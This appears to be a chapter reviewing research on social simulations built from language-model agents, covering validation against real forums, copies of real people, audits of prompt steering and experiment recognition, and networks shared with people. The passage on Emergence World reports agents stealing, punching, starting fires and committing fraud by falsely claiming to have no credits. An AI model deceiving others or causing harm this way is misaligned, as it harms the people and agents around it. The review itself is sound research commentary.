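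The base model was an uncensored version of Mistral, so agents could express disagreement and hostility. Each run began with 50 agents, and every day new ones joined and inactive ones left. The table gives averages per 30 days, except for the last two rows, which are medians.

| | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Users active per day | 37.3 | 32.7 |
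| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Messages per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Mean toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.119 |
| Connections held by the most connected 1% of users | 7.2% | 20.3% |
| Opening posts written by the most active 1% of users | 5.1% | 30.4% |

Tomašević and colleagues checked whether the 99 per cent confidence intervals for the simulation and the forum overlapped. They did for users, opening posts and daily active users, but not for comments, thread length or toxicity.

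The matches are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers had used ten one-month samples of the same forum to set how many agents joined and left and how often they posted, so the agreement on users and opening posts mostly shows that the tuning worked. The test was also lenient, because Voat varied so much from month to month that only large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, could be reliably detected. Daily active users, for example, counted as a match even though the simulated figure was 14 per cent higher.

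The simulated months were also too alike. The number of users had a standard deviation of 30 across the runs and 170 across the Voat periods. Some of Voat's variation may reflect the forum's growth and decline over several years, which the simulation did not try to reproduce.

Nearly all the simulated topics (99.6 per cent) had a close counterpart on Voat. This is unsurprising, because the agents' interests came from a list of technology subjects and the links they shared came from the forum. The figure also does not show how many of Voat's topics the agents never raised.

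### Where the simulated forum went wrong

The mismatches are more informative, because Tomašević and colleagues can link most of them to design choices. They had set the action menu to produce a realistic ratio of comments to posts, but the simulation still produced too many comments. Two features probably contributed to this surplus. One comment can set off a chain of others, and agents answer messages that mention them before they start their allotted actions, so these replies don't count toward the allotment.

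The simulated forum also lacked dominant users. Its most connected agents had far smaller shares of the connections than the most connected users on Voat, even though its feed ranked posts by popularity, which should concentrate attention. The researchers suggest three causes: agents varied little in how active they were (none could take more than ten allotted actions in an hour), the rules for what they saw were simple, and they had no memory. Only 5.9 per cent of the simulated connections involved more than one exchange, compared with 8.7 per cent on Voat. The program also chose at random which recommended post an agent would comment on, which probably spread attention more evenly than people's own choices would.

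Too much of the simulation's hostility appeared in opening posts. A classifier estimated the probability that each text was toxic. Simulated opening posts averaged 0.116, almost four times the real 0.031, while simulated comments averaged 0.161, somewhat below the real 0.189. Multiplying these averages by the number of texts suggests that opening posts accounted for about a third of the total toxicity in the simulation but only a ninth on Voat. A moderator who checked only opening posts would therefore look much more useful in the simulation than on the real forum.

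Tomašević and colleagues attribute the hostile openings to the personas, the prompts for opening posts and the links they supplied. In separate ten-day runs, they changed one setting at a time. Neutral personas reduced mean toxicity by 47 per cent, while removing only the political leanings had no clear effect. Even with the original settings, mean toxicity in these shorter runs was 0.459, more than three times the figure in the main simulation, so they are better evidence that personas affect toxicity than of how much changing them would improve the 30-day runs.

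Agents' comments were more toxic than opening posts, but they did not become more toxic as a thread went on. This fits the stateless design, since an agent saw at most three earlier messages in a thread. Agents picked up one another's wording, but the similarity faded over about three messages and then levelled off.

A small forum with short threads suits agents without memory, and the researchers expect larger mismatches in bigger communities.

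### A voting experiment with 20,000 agents

A simulation can resemble a community's past and still be wrong about how people would respond to something new. Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, tested agents' responses by rerunning a well-known Facebook experiment with them. In the original, which covered 61 million people, Facebook showed some users a reminder to vote on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections and others the same reminder with pictures of friends who had voted. The version with friends raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, according to voting records, while the plain reminder had no detectable effect. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, found another significant increase when they repeated the experiment in 2012.

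Shirani and Bayati gave 20,000 agents ages, jobs and education levels from US census data and placed them at random in a real Twitter network. The agents used three versions of GPT-4.1, and those with more education and more demanding jobs got the more capable versions. Over 30 simulated days, each active agent read up to five posts and then rated its likelihood of voting from 0 to 4. In some versions of the simulation, a slogan urging the agent to vote appeared just above this question. In others, the agent also saw how many users were likely to vote and the account numbers of up to six users it followed who planned to vote. On election day, each agent reported whether it had voted.

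The message about other users worked better, as it had on Facebook, but its direct effect was 3.9 percentage points, ten times the Facebook figure. Its effect on friends was too small relative to its direct effect. When every agent received the message, turnout rose by 5.6 points, and Shirani and Bayati treat the extra 1.7 points as influence that spread through the network. That is about 0.4 indirect votes for each direct one, compared with 4.7 in the Facebook experiment, which produced an estimated 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through friends.

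Shirani and Bayati offer several explanations. Their agents could see the message repeatedly for weeks, while Facebook's users saw it on one day. The agents also had few distractions. In *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over* (Kwok, 2025), Shirani says a person might read the message, see a friend's post about a soccer game and forget about the election. The spread may have been weak because the agents had no close relationships outside the platform, and Shirani notes that seeing one's wife vote means more than seeing that an account plans to.

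The prompts probably inflated the effect too. The message appeared directly above the question it was meant to influence. On election day, the prompt repeated the agent's latest rating and included an instruction to consider it when answering. This made some of the similarity between the results for intentions and votes almost inevitable, but Shirani and Bayati treat that similarity as evidence that stated intentions are a reliable guide to voting.

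The right message's win is also less impressive than it would be in a new experiment, because the Facebook results appeared in *Nature* in 2012 and were probably in GPT-4.1's training data.

### Agents that follow a dislike

Yang and colleagues used OASIS to repeat another human experiment, a 2013 study by Lev Muchnik and colleagues that tested for a herd effect, in which people copy the votes they see. Yang's team took about 117,000 real Reddit comments and gave some an initial like, others an initial dislike and the rest neither. Then 3,600 agents running on Llama 3 8B voted on the comments.

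Comments that began with a like ended up with similar scores from agents and people, but those that began with a dislike scored much lower among agents. Agents tended to add more dislikes or give fewer likes, while people were more likely to correct the dislike by voting the comment up. A simulation built this way could therefore exaggerate the damage a few hostile voters can do.

The number of agents also mattered. In a separate test with false posts, 100 agents showed no herd effect, but 10,000 agents wrote more disagreement under posts that began with a dislike. A small trial run can therefore miss behaviour that appears in the full simulation. In this test the herd effect was helpful, because the agents were disagreeing with false posts.

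OASIS did somewhat better at reproducing how 198 real posts had spread on Twitter, with an error of about 30 per cent. It roughly matched the number of users reached, but its chains of reposts were too short, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a simplified recommender and a lack of detail about users.

### Realism in one setting and not another

Agents that imitate one community well may fail in another. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) imitated very active X users in English and German political discussions from 2023. They either showed a small Llama model examples of a user's past replies or fine-tuned it (trained it further) on real replies.

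BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much wording the generated replies share with what the users actually wrote. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.02 to 0.24 in English, but only from 0.005 to 0.02 in German.

The researchers also trained a separate program to predict whether a user would answer a given post. Users had answered half of the test posts, so guessing would be right about half the time. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed replies and false alarms, was 0.97 in English and about 0.70 in German. The researchers had collected almost a hundred times as many replies in English as in German, and they suspect that the underlying language models also represent English better. They advise running a simulation only in the setting where its parts were fitted and checked, and reporting those parts' accuracy alongside the results.

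A program that scores 0.97 can still produce an unrealistic user. If someone sees 1,000 posts and answers 10, the English program, at its error rates, would predict nearly all 10 replies and about 28 that never happened. The simulated user would then reply almost four times as often as the real one. The study's test does not reveal this problem because half of its posts had replies, a far higher share than in most people's feeds.

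### Copies of real people

Researchers can make each agent a copy of a particular person instead of inventing personas. Joon Sung Park, who led the work on SimReddit and Smallville, tried this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate each participant, the researchers gave the base model the interview transcript and asked it to answer as that person.

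The study's best-known result, from its first version, is that the agents reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses simulated adults to evaluate Canada's AI strategy, repeats this figure. It does not mean that the agents got 85 per cent of the answers right, because this kind of score divides the agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains. The latest version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives the underlying figures.

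| Source of the answers | Survey answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

On the relative scale, giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75 per cent, so 85 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The interviews still closed almost half of the gap between the demographic agents' accuracy and how consistently people repeat their own answers.

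In the economic games, none of these agents predicted people's choices better than the average choice did. In the five experiments, the agents ranked the effects in roughly the right order but greatly exaggerated them. The typical exaggeration was 8.2-fold for agents given demographic details and 4.9-fold for agents given interviews and surveys combined. The voting simulation also picked the right winner but overstated its effect. Such exaggeration matters when researchers use agents to plan a study, because the number of participants needed falls with the square of the expected effect. Researchers who relied on an effect exaggerated 4.9-fold would recruit about 1/24 of the participants they needed.

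Park and colleagues also warn that "accuracy for individuals does not guarantee fidelity for a population". If 60 out of 100 people support a policy, predicting that everyone supports it is right 60 times but produces a unanimous population. In their data, even the best-informed agents varied less than people, and their attitudes followed ideology too closely. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for the participants, 0.38 for these agents and 0.57 for demographic agents. A platform filled with such agents would start out more ideologically divided than the people it represents, similar to what Michailidis and colleagues found with detailed partisan personas.

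### Do the copies work on new questions?

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested copies of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. An earlier study of the same copies had reported a relative accuracy of 88 per cent. Peng and colleagues invited the people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article, and asked the copies the same questions.

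The correlation between people's answers and those of their copies averaged only 0.20. It was 0.15 for agents given only demographic details, so the 500 answers did help the copies predict how people ranked relative to one another. But the copies' answers were barely closer to people's than the demographic agents' were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the copies scored 0.748, the demographic agents 0.746, the base model with no description of the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The copies also varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate.

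Most of these tests used GPT-4.1, and switching to newer base models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the results overall. The copies also seemed to rely on published research. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same effect. This strengthens the suspicion that GPT-4.1's knowledge of the Facebook experiment helped Shirani and Bayati's agents.

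The results of the two studies of copies are more consistent than their headline figures suggest. Park's interviews covered many of the same topics as the survey. They contained the answers to about 10% of the questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about another 40%. Many of Peng's questions were less related to what the copies had been told. Copies therefore seem most useful when a new question is close to what the person has already discussed. Each copy answered alone in both studies, so neither study shows how a community of copies would behave.

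Companies already sell predictions based on this kind of simulation. Peng and colleagues report that Simile, which is based on the interview study, raised $100 million, and that a similar company, Aaru, is valued at about $1 billion. Park founded Simile with his co-authors Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, and another co-author, Robb Willer, owns shares in it. Jonne Kamphorst, also a co-author, co-founded Prior Foundry, which simulates populations too. The team designed the study and collected the data before Simile or Prior Foundry existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

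Stanford holds the interviews, and the participants agreed only to academic use. The companies cannot build products from these interviews, so the study's accuracy figures do not apply directly to the products they sell. To judge a product's accuracy, a customer would need to see its predictions compared with real people's answers to similar questions.

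## Do the patterns come from the agents or from the experimenter?

A simulated society can resemble a real one for reasons that have little to do with how its agents interact. The researcher may have written the behaviour into the prompt, or the base model may have learned it in training. The training data includes a great deal of published social science, so a pattern that seems to emerge among agents may be a published finding that the model is reproducing. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) call this "data leakage" in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the journal version of their review.

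A simulation can produce the same graph whether or not the experimenter steered the agents, so the results alone rarely show where a pattern came from. To find out, researchers have to change the prompt or the base model and check whether the pattern persists.

### How researchers judge their own simulations

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers in which several agents interact and the aim is to reproduce human behaviour. They classified each paper by the main evidence it offered that the agents were realistic, and some papers offered more than one kind:

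- 14 papers pointed to a resemblance to well-known social patterns, such as echo chambers, often without measuring it.
- 12 relied on judgement, with the researchers, paid online workers or another language model deciding whether the agents seemed human.
- 12 compared the agents with human data, such as real posts or the results of an experiment on people.

In 15 of the 35 papers, all the evidence was subjective. Some researchers defend using language models as judges by saying that they do the job as well as people. Larooij and Törnberg reply that this is an argument against using people, who are poor at recognising machine-written text. Resemblance to a famous pattern has a different weakness as evidence, because famous patterns are more likely to be described in the base model's training data.

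Human data are better evidence, but researchers often compare the wrong thing. Several social media simulations were meant to test algorithms, but researchers checked the wording of the posts. To test an algorithm, they need to check when users react and to whom, which is closer to what the Voat comparison measured. Larooij and Törnberg also found that no paper had varied its settings enough to identify which ones drove the results.

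The journal version acknowledges that one person did all the classifying. The search dates from March 2025, before much of the work described in earlier sections.

### Six requirements

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) is a much larger audit, covering 576 studies in 350 papers from December 2022 to May 2026. PIMMUR stands for six requirements that the researchers drew up after a pilot review of 39 papers.

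| Requirement | What it asks for | Example of a failure | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values | Agents choosing friends have only names and friend counts | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | The prompt simply tells one agent that ten others chose option A | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | Agents spreading a rumour just reword the last message | 83.5% |
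| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the result | The prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is about | The set-up copies a famous one, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | Researchers compare a simulated network only with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

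Of the 576 studies, 91.1 per cent clearly failed at least one requirement and only 14 (2.4 per cent) met all six. The rest did not clearly fail any requirement but left out information the auditors needed. The table's percentages exclude such gaps, so the auditors treat them as upper limits.

The headline figure is less harsh than it sounds, because a study counts as failing if it misses just one of the six requirements. Even if every study met the first three, and failures on the other three were independent, the pass rates on those three would leave only about 6 per cent of studies meeting all six.

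The requirements also fit some studies better than others. The audit objects to telling agents how many friends everyone has, because people rarely know this, but acknowledges that online platforms display follower counts. A study of a platform could reasonably show its agents these counts.

### Do the models recognise the experiment?

To test unawareness, the auditors gave the instructions from each study to six language models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to work out what the study was about and what result to expect. Three language models marked the answers. The six models were right in 65.2 per cent of cases, with rates of about 84 per cent for strategic games and 63 per cent for simulations of polarisation and echo chambers. The auditors also cite Cau and colleagues' debates about the ship of Theseus as an example of a design that models can easily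 identify.

In the pilot review, earlier models such as GPT-4o recognised 50.8 per cent of experiments. Newer models are probably better at recognising them, but the pilot covered far fewer papers, so some of the increase may come from the choice of studies.

A model that can name an experiment when asked may not draw on that knowledge while it plays a user. Many of the studies also used older models than the six tested. The 65.2 per cent figure therefore measures the risk that recognition distorted results, not how many it distorted. Human experiments carry the same risk. In a 1959 report by the psychologist Martin Orne, cited in the audit, an effect appeared only among participants who could state the hypothesis.

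One possible remedy is a base model trained only on historical text, such as Talkie. Its training data should contain nothing about experiments devised later, but it would also lack any information about social media.

### How much steering is too much?

The same six models also judged whether each study's prompts contained steering, meaning instructions that push agents towards the result under study. On average, they flagged 50.6 per cent of the prompts. (The table gives slightly different failure rates for steering and recognition because it counts a study as failing when at least three of the six models say so.)

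The models behind this average disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 found steering in 72 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 27 per cent. The auditors compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.61 and averaged 0.49, which is only moderate agreement. When language models decided which papers belonged in the audit, their agreement with people was higher, at 0.91.

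Many of the disagreements were about personality traits, which the models tended to classify as steering but the human judges considered a normal part of a persona. A different panel of models could therefore have put the share of steered prompts well above or well below half. The models' mistake is understandable, since persona details can steer agents unintentionally, as the partisan statements drawn from survey answers did on Larooij and Törnberg's platform.

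### Five experiments run again

The auditors then repeated five published experiments and changed the parts that broke their rules.

In a simulation by Y. Liu and colleagues (2024), agents discuss a false news story that two of them receive at the start. The agents' prompt included a statement that people often show confirmation bias and the instruction "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". When the auditors reran the simulation with 30 agents and 20 rounds of discussion, 56 per cent of agents ended up believing the story with the instruction and 33 per cent without it. Rewording the prompts narrowed the gap from 23 to 16 percentage points.

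Agents that received the instruction had repeated it word for word in their reasoning. Agents without it asked for "independent verification" and relied more on the training of the base model, GPT-3.5. When the story was a scientific falsehood, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, all the agents rejected it within five rounds in nearly every run. Training had a similar influence on Chuang's climate sceptics, who drifted towards the facts. The rerun did not include a human group, so it is unclear whether 33 per cent is any more realistic than 56.

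**Balanced friendships.** The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that groups of three tend towards balance. Three friends are balanced, and so are two friends with a common enemy. The version tested here also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. In Cisneros-Velarde's 2024 simulation, each agent learned who liked whom and then chose a new opinion of another agent, either positive or negative. Agents sometimes cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When the auditors gave the agents personalities and let them work out the relationships from conversation, the share of balanced groups fell from 61 to 34 per cent.

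The audit's conclusion that balance "vanishes" goes too far. The auditors ran the simulation ten times from each of the 64 possible arrangements of likes and dislikes. If both members of a pair must feel the same way, as the definition implies, only five of those arrangements, or 8 per cent, are balanced, so the rise to 34 per cent is substantial. It may not support Heider's theory, however, because the agents were friendlier in the rerun, and a group in which everyone likes everyone counts as balanced. Agents also tended to stay friends with two others who were enemies, contrary to the theory.

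X. Liu and colleagues (2025) had 15 agents play a game of telephone, with instructions to pass the message along "as accurately as possible". The meaning drifted faster when the instructions left out that phrase. The audit treats the phrase as steering, but people playing this game are usually trying to repeat what they heard, so the phrase could equally be part of the task.

**Conformity.** Cho and colleagues (2025) told an agent how many others had chosen each answer to a question, then checked whether it changed its own. In the rerun, the agent had to learn the others' views by talking to them. The odds that it changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original design as in the rerun. Agents may have been less suggestible in conversation, or just less sure what the majority thought. A platform that displays likes is more like the original design than the rerun.

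**Network growth.** In De Marzo and colleagues' 2023 simulation, agents joined a network one at a time and chose friends after seeing how many each member already had. A few agents became extremely popular, as happens in many real networks. The auditors reran the simulation with the friend counts hidden and had each newcomer chat with every member before choosing. The network kept much the same shape. However, the rerun had only 300 agents, compared with 2,500 in the original, which makes it a weak test of this pattern.

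The auditors picked these five partly because each broke the rule on steering or recognition, so we cannot use the reruns to estimate how many of the 576 studies would give different results if repeated. The reruns also mostly used older base models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They do show that a sentence or two in a prompt can account for a large part of a published effect.

### Five towns with the same rules

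The base model can matter even more than the prompt. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a company report from May 2026, describes five simulated towns that differed only in the model behind their agents. *Emergence World*, by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), gives the full details.

Each town had ten agents with roles such as scientist, engineer and conflict mediator. They had to earn energy to stay alive, and they could pass laws at the town hall with 70 per cent of the vote. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception. The table shows one 15-day run per town, with crimes defined as punches, thefts and arson.

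| Base model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (town ended after about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |

(The breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues gives 237 crimes for the mixed town.)

A researcher who had used only Claude might have concluded that ten strangers with a constitution will govern themselves peacefully, and one who had used only Grok that they will destroy one another within days, but neither conclusion would be about people. The company ran each version several times and found the same broad outcomes, so chance is unlikely to explain such large differences.

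Some outcomes don't reflect social behaviour. GPT-5-mini's agents died because they failed to take the actions that would have earned them energy. The designers also chose which crimes agents could commit by including software commands for punching, stealing and starting fires.

The ranking also depends on what counts as wrongdoing. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases of fraud in the Claude town, more than in any other town. Typically, an agent said it had no credits left and begged others for some, while the town's records showed that it still had credits. The town's politics were less healthy than its crime figures suggest, since 98 per cent of votes supported whatever was proposed.

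The mixed town provides some evidence that agents respond to their neighbours. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Claude agents went from no crimes to three in 8,168 actions. Emergence AI suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers, but three crimes are weak evidence for that. The Grok agents' behaviour changed much more, though that result comes from three agents in one run. The company says it is not making causal claims about the models.

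Repeating a simulation with several base models would reveal differences as large as these. Agreement between models is more reassuring, but it cannot rule out data leakage, because the models were probably trained on many of the same studies.

### The case for simulation

In defence of the method, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that its problems are serious but solvable. They identify five:

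- Agents vary too little.
- They misrepresent particular groups.
- They are too eager to please.
- They can give humanlike answers for reasons unlike a person's.
- They may fail in unfamiliar situations.

Their proposed remedies include richer personas, such as interview transcripts, and further training on data from social science.

Their strongest evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. After adjustment for measurement error, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, compared with 0.84 for predictions by ordinary people. Anthis and colleagues describe this as predicting 91 per cent of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83 per cent.

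This is impressive, but it is only indirect evidence about simulated communities, because participants in survey experiments answer alone and the test involved no interaction. A correlation can also be high when every predicted effect is several times too large, as many were in Park's study of interviewed adults. Anthis and colleagues also point out that Hewitt's team did not report how well GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to predict, which would be the most useful for making discoveries.

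Anthis and colleagues also suggest asking the model to predict, as an expert, what people would do, instead of telling it to play a person. An expert is supposed to know what the experiment is about, so this approach deliberately breaks the audit's rule on unawareness. That doesn't matter for a forecast, which only has to be accurate. But the model must not have already seen the results, so the fairest test is to publish its predictions before anyone collects the human data. Anthis and colleagues recommend this and would like human experts' forecasts published alongside the model's.

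The two sides disagree most about whether better models will help. Anthis and colleagues expect progress in AI to make simulations more accurate. The audit's results suggest that this progress may also make it easier for models to recognise experiments. Newer base models also did not improve Peng's copies of real people overall. More capable models could well become better at forecasting human behaviour but less suitable as naive participants.

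For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies, which look for problems in a design before people take part, and for exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm. They would also use pilots to estimate the size of an effect, which seems unwise given how much agents tend to exaggerate effects.

Comparisons within a simulation are also fairly reliable. If two versions of a platform have the same personas, prompts and base model, steering alone cannot explain a difference between them. Steering can still hide or magnify a difference, and researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison with other prompts and models. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* asks them to report which choices they varied, which results held up and which assumptions they never tested. It would require the least checking for studies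 that explore an idea, more for those that claim to have found a mechanism, and the most for those that offer policy advice.

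## What happens on networks that people and agents knowingly share?

When people join a simulated network, some of the behaviour under study no longer depends on a prompt or a base model. Researchers can see how people react to agents, which a closed simulation cannot show however well its agents imitate people. The researchers also take on duties to their volunteers, who can be upset or misled by reading a debate between agents.

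### Letting people in

YSocial has a public web interface that lets people join a network with agents. Volunteers register, log in and see a timeline much like an ordinary social media site's, with posts, comment threads, likes and shares. Accounts have profile pages, and so do the news outlets whose stories the agents discuss. Researchers use a separate administrator panel.

YSocial's automatic labels for emotion and toxicity would let researchers compare volunteers' posts with agents' posts on the same scales. Consent forms should mention that volunteers' posts would be sent to Google, whose Perspective service produces the toxicity scores. Researchers also have to decide how fast the simulated clock runs. If it runs too fast, the agents could go through several simulated hours while a person spends ten minutes on a reply.

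Google DeepMind's Deliberate Lab, which started with live groups of people, is an open-source website where researchers build experiments from ready-made stages, such as a survey, a group chat, an election and a payment (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, *Deliberate Lab*, 2025). An agent can join as a participant with a persona, or as a mediator that, for example, keeps a discussion polite.

Agents in early versions were awkward with people. They answered nearly every message, gave old messages too much weight, and made puns when the software assigned names such as "Anonymous Bear". Agents built on faster base models replied so quickly that they dominated the conversation. The developers now have agents decide whether a reply is needed, and delay the agents' messages to match a chosen typing speed. The delay gives people time to talk but removes one of the easiest ways to spot an agent.

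In the year after the site opened in October 2024, 88 experimenters created 597 experiments, and the software logged 9,195 participant entries. Much of this research did not involve agents. Of the 222 experiments from the last six months, 60 had an agent set up as a mediator and 28 had one set up as a participant. About three-quarters of the 222 never had a participant, which suggests they were trial runs.

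The largest study that Qian and colleagues describe in detail put 1,000 people, and no agents, in groups of four to see whether knowing one another's gender affected whom they elected as leader. In a bargaining experiment with 300 people, each person had a private AI assistant. Another team used the site to test a forum moderator "before we unleash a bot on the actual public internet". Testing on volunteers first is sensible because they can report a bad moderator and leave.

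### Ten minutes with thirty agents

*Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025) reports an experiment in which 122 people used an imitation of X to form an opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Each person shared the network with 30 agents running on GPT-4o-mini and no other people. The agents had posted, commented and liked for ten rounds before the person arrived, and they wrote nothing new during the person's ten minutes on the network. This kept the conditions equal, but anyone who commented got no answer, so the experience was more like reading an old debate than joining one.

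About half of the participants saw a polarised debate, in which the agents held strong opinions, wrote emotionally and conceded little. The rest saw a moderate one, in which agents admitted doubts and engaged with opposing views. The feed was either balanced or had 70 per cent of its posts on one side. Participants then rated the debate from 1 to 5.

| What participants saw in the debate | Polarised | Moderate |
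|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | 4.46 | 3.35 |
| Emotion | 3.58 | 2.44 |
| Group identity | 3.00 | 2.59 |
| Bias | 3.51 | 2.92 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 2.07 | 2.90 |

All five differences are statistically significant, and those for polarisation, emotion and uncertainty are large. But the researchers had set up the polarised agents to write with emotion and certainty, so these ratings mainly confirm that people noticed. The lower uncertainty rating means that participants saw less doubt in the posts, not that they became more certain themselves. The rise in group identity is more interesting because the polarised agents' style was mostly about tone and conviction, but only two of the four questions meant to measure group identity were usable.

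Participants' behaviour is better evidence of an effect on them. They wrote an average of 0.28 comments in the polarised debate and 0.77 in the moderate one. Donkers and Ziegler suggest that the hostile debate may have put off a group with mostly moderate views, and that people with stronger opinions might react differently. Participants were also more active when the feed was tilted against basic income than when it was balanced. Nearly a fifth of participants only read. The activity figures work out to 137 people, not 122, so they may not cover exactly the same sample as the ratings.

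Opinions hardly moved. The largest average shift was 0.41 points against basic income, among people who saw the polarised debate through a feed also tilted against it. Each group had only about 20 people, so this shift could be chance. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025), a companion paper that also reports on 122 participants, concludes that the tone of a debate influences people's opinions without them consciously weighing it up. Given the weak result in the main study, this conclusion is better treated as a hypothesis to test in a longer experiment.

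### When agents are quicker to follow

Agents could also change a network without persuading anyone, by copying others more readily than people do. Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues examined this in a study published in *npj Complexity* on 6 November 2026. According to an article in the Russian newspaper Век, *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), they began with data from two earlier experiments on people. In one, 277 participants judged energy policies, knowing what share of other people supported them. In the other, 284 decided whether to switch to a messaging app that some of their acquaintances already used.

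The researchers then gave the same tasks to five language models. Overall, the models had a lower threshold, meaning they made a choice after seeing fewer people make it. A threshold model is simpler than the averaging models of opinion described earlier, because each member of the network has either adopted the behaviour or not.

Suppose six friends are considering a new messaging app, and each can see who has already switched. These numbers are invented:

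| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eve | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others who must switch first | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Ana switches to the app unprompted and Ben follows. Cleo and Dev each need to see three users before they switch, so the app stops at two. If an agent that needs to see only two users takes Cleo's place, it switches and becomes the third. Dev then switches, followed by Eve, who needs four users, and Finn, who needs five. Replacing Cleo with the agent has raised the number of users from two to six, counting the agent itself. This happens only if the agent's switch brings the total up to the number the next person needs. If Dev needed four users instead of three, the agent would switch and nobody would follow.

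Feng's team ran 155,520 simulations on 18 networks of real friendships among American teenagers, gradually increasing the share of agents. Even a fairly small share raised the final number of adopters. An early version of the work, *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Hitz, Feng and colleagues, 2025), found that agents also made behaviour spread faster.

The finding fits with OASIS, where agents were more inclined than people to follow an initial dislike. But the models only answered questionnaires and a program calculated the rest, so the finding was not tested in a real community. If the count of adopters includes agents, as Век's description implies, they account for some of the increase. In the example, one of the four extra users is the agent. People may also pay less attention to a contact they know is a machine, so the effect could be weaker on a network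 that labels its agents.

### Chirper's agents and Mastodon's people

Chirper.ai is a public site that resembles X, except that every account is an agent. Someone gives each agent a backstory, and it then acts without further instructions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) describes how each agent keeps a record of its past posts and actions and repeatedly chooses from a menu that includes posting, replying, liking, following and searching the web. This closely resembles YSocial's design, with a memory added.

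The base model may favour some actions by itself, as with YSocial's menu, so the paper seems too confident in maintaining that simply asking agents to choose introduces no bias towards any action. Researchers can see how much the backstory matters by comparing the 4,805 agents that lack one with the rest.

One collection of Chirper data contains 7.7 million posts by more than 65,000 agents and, for comparison, 16 million posts by over 117,000 users of Mastodon, a decentralised network of mostly human users. That is about 118 posts per agent and 137 per Mastodon user, so the agents did not post more on average, although a fair comparison would need figures covering equal periods. The more important differences between agents and people were in posting habits, abusive content and network structure. Like people, Chirper's agents tended to connect with others similar to themselves.

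### Moltbook's crowds

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, works like Reddit, but only agents are supposed to post. The agents run on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected nearly 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. They found 184,909 active agents, about 12 per cent of the 1.5 million that Moltbook said had registered. Activity peaked soon after the launch at about 124,000 agents a week and had fallen to less than a tenth of that by the autumn.

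Activity on Moltbook resembles activity on human social networks in several ways. A few posts attract huge discussions while most get little attention, and a few communities receive most of the posts. Interest in a post also fades in a similar way. On Twitter, the percentage growth rate of a conversation is roughly inversely proportional to its age, so the rate at ten hours is about a tenth of the rate at one hour. De Marzo and colleagues fitted a somewhat steeper curve to Moltbook, where the rate falls to about a seventeenth over the same period.

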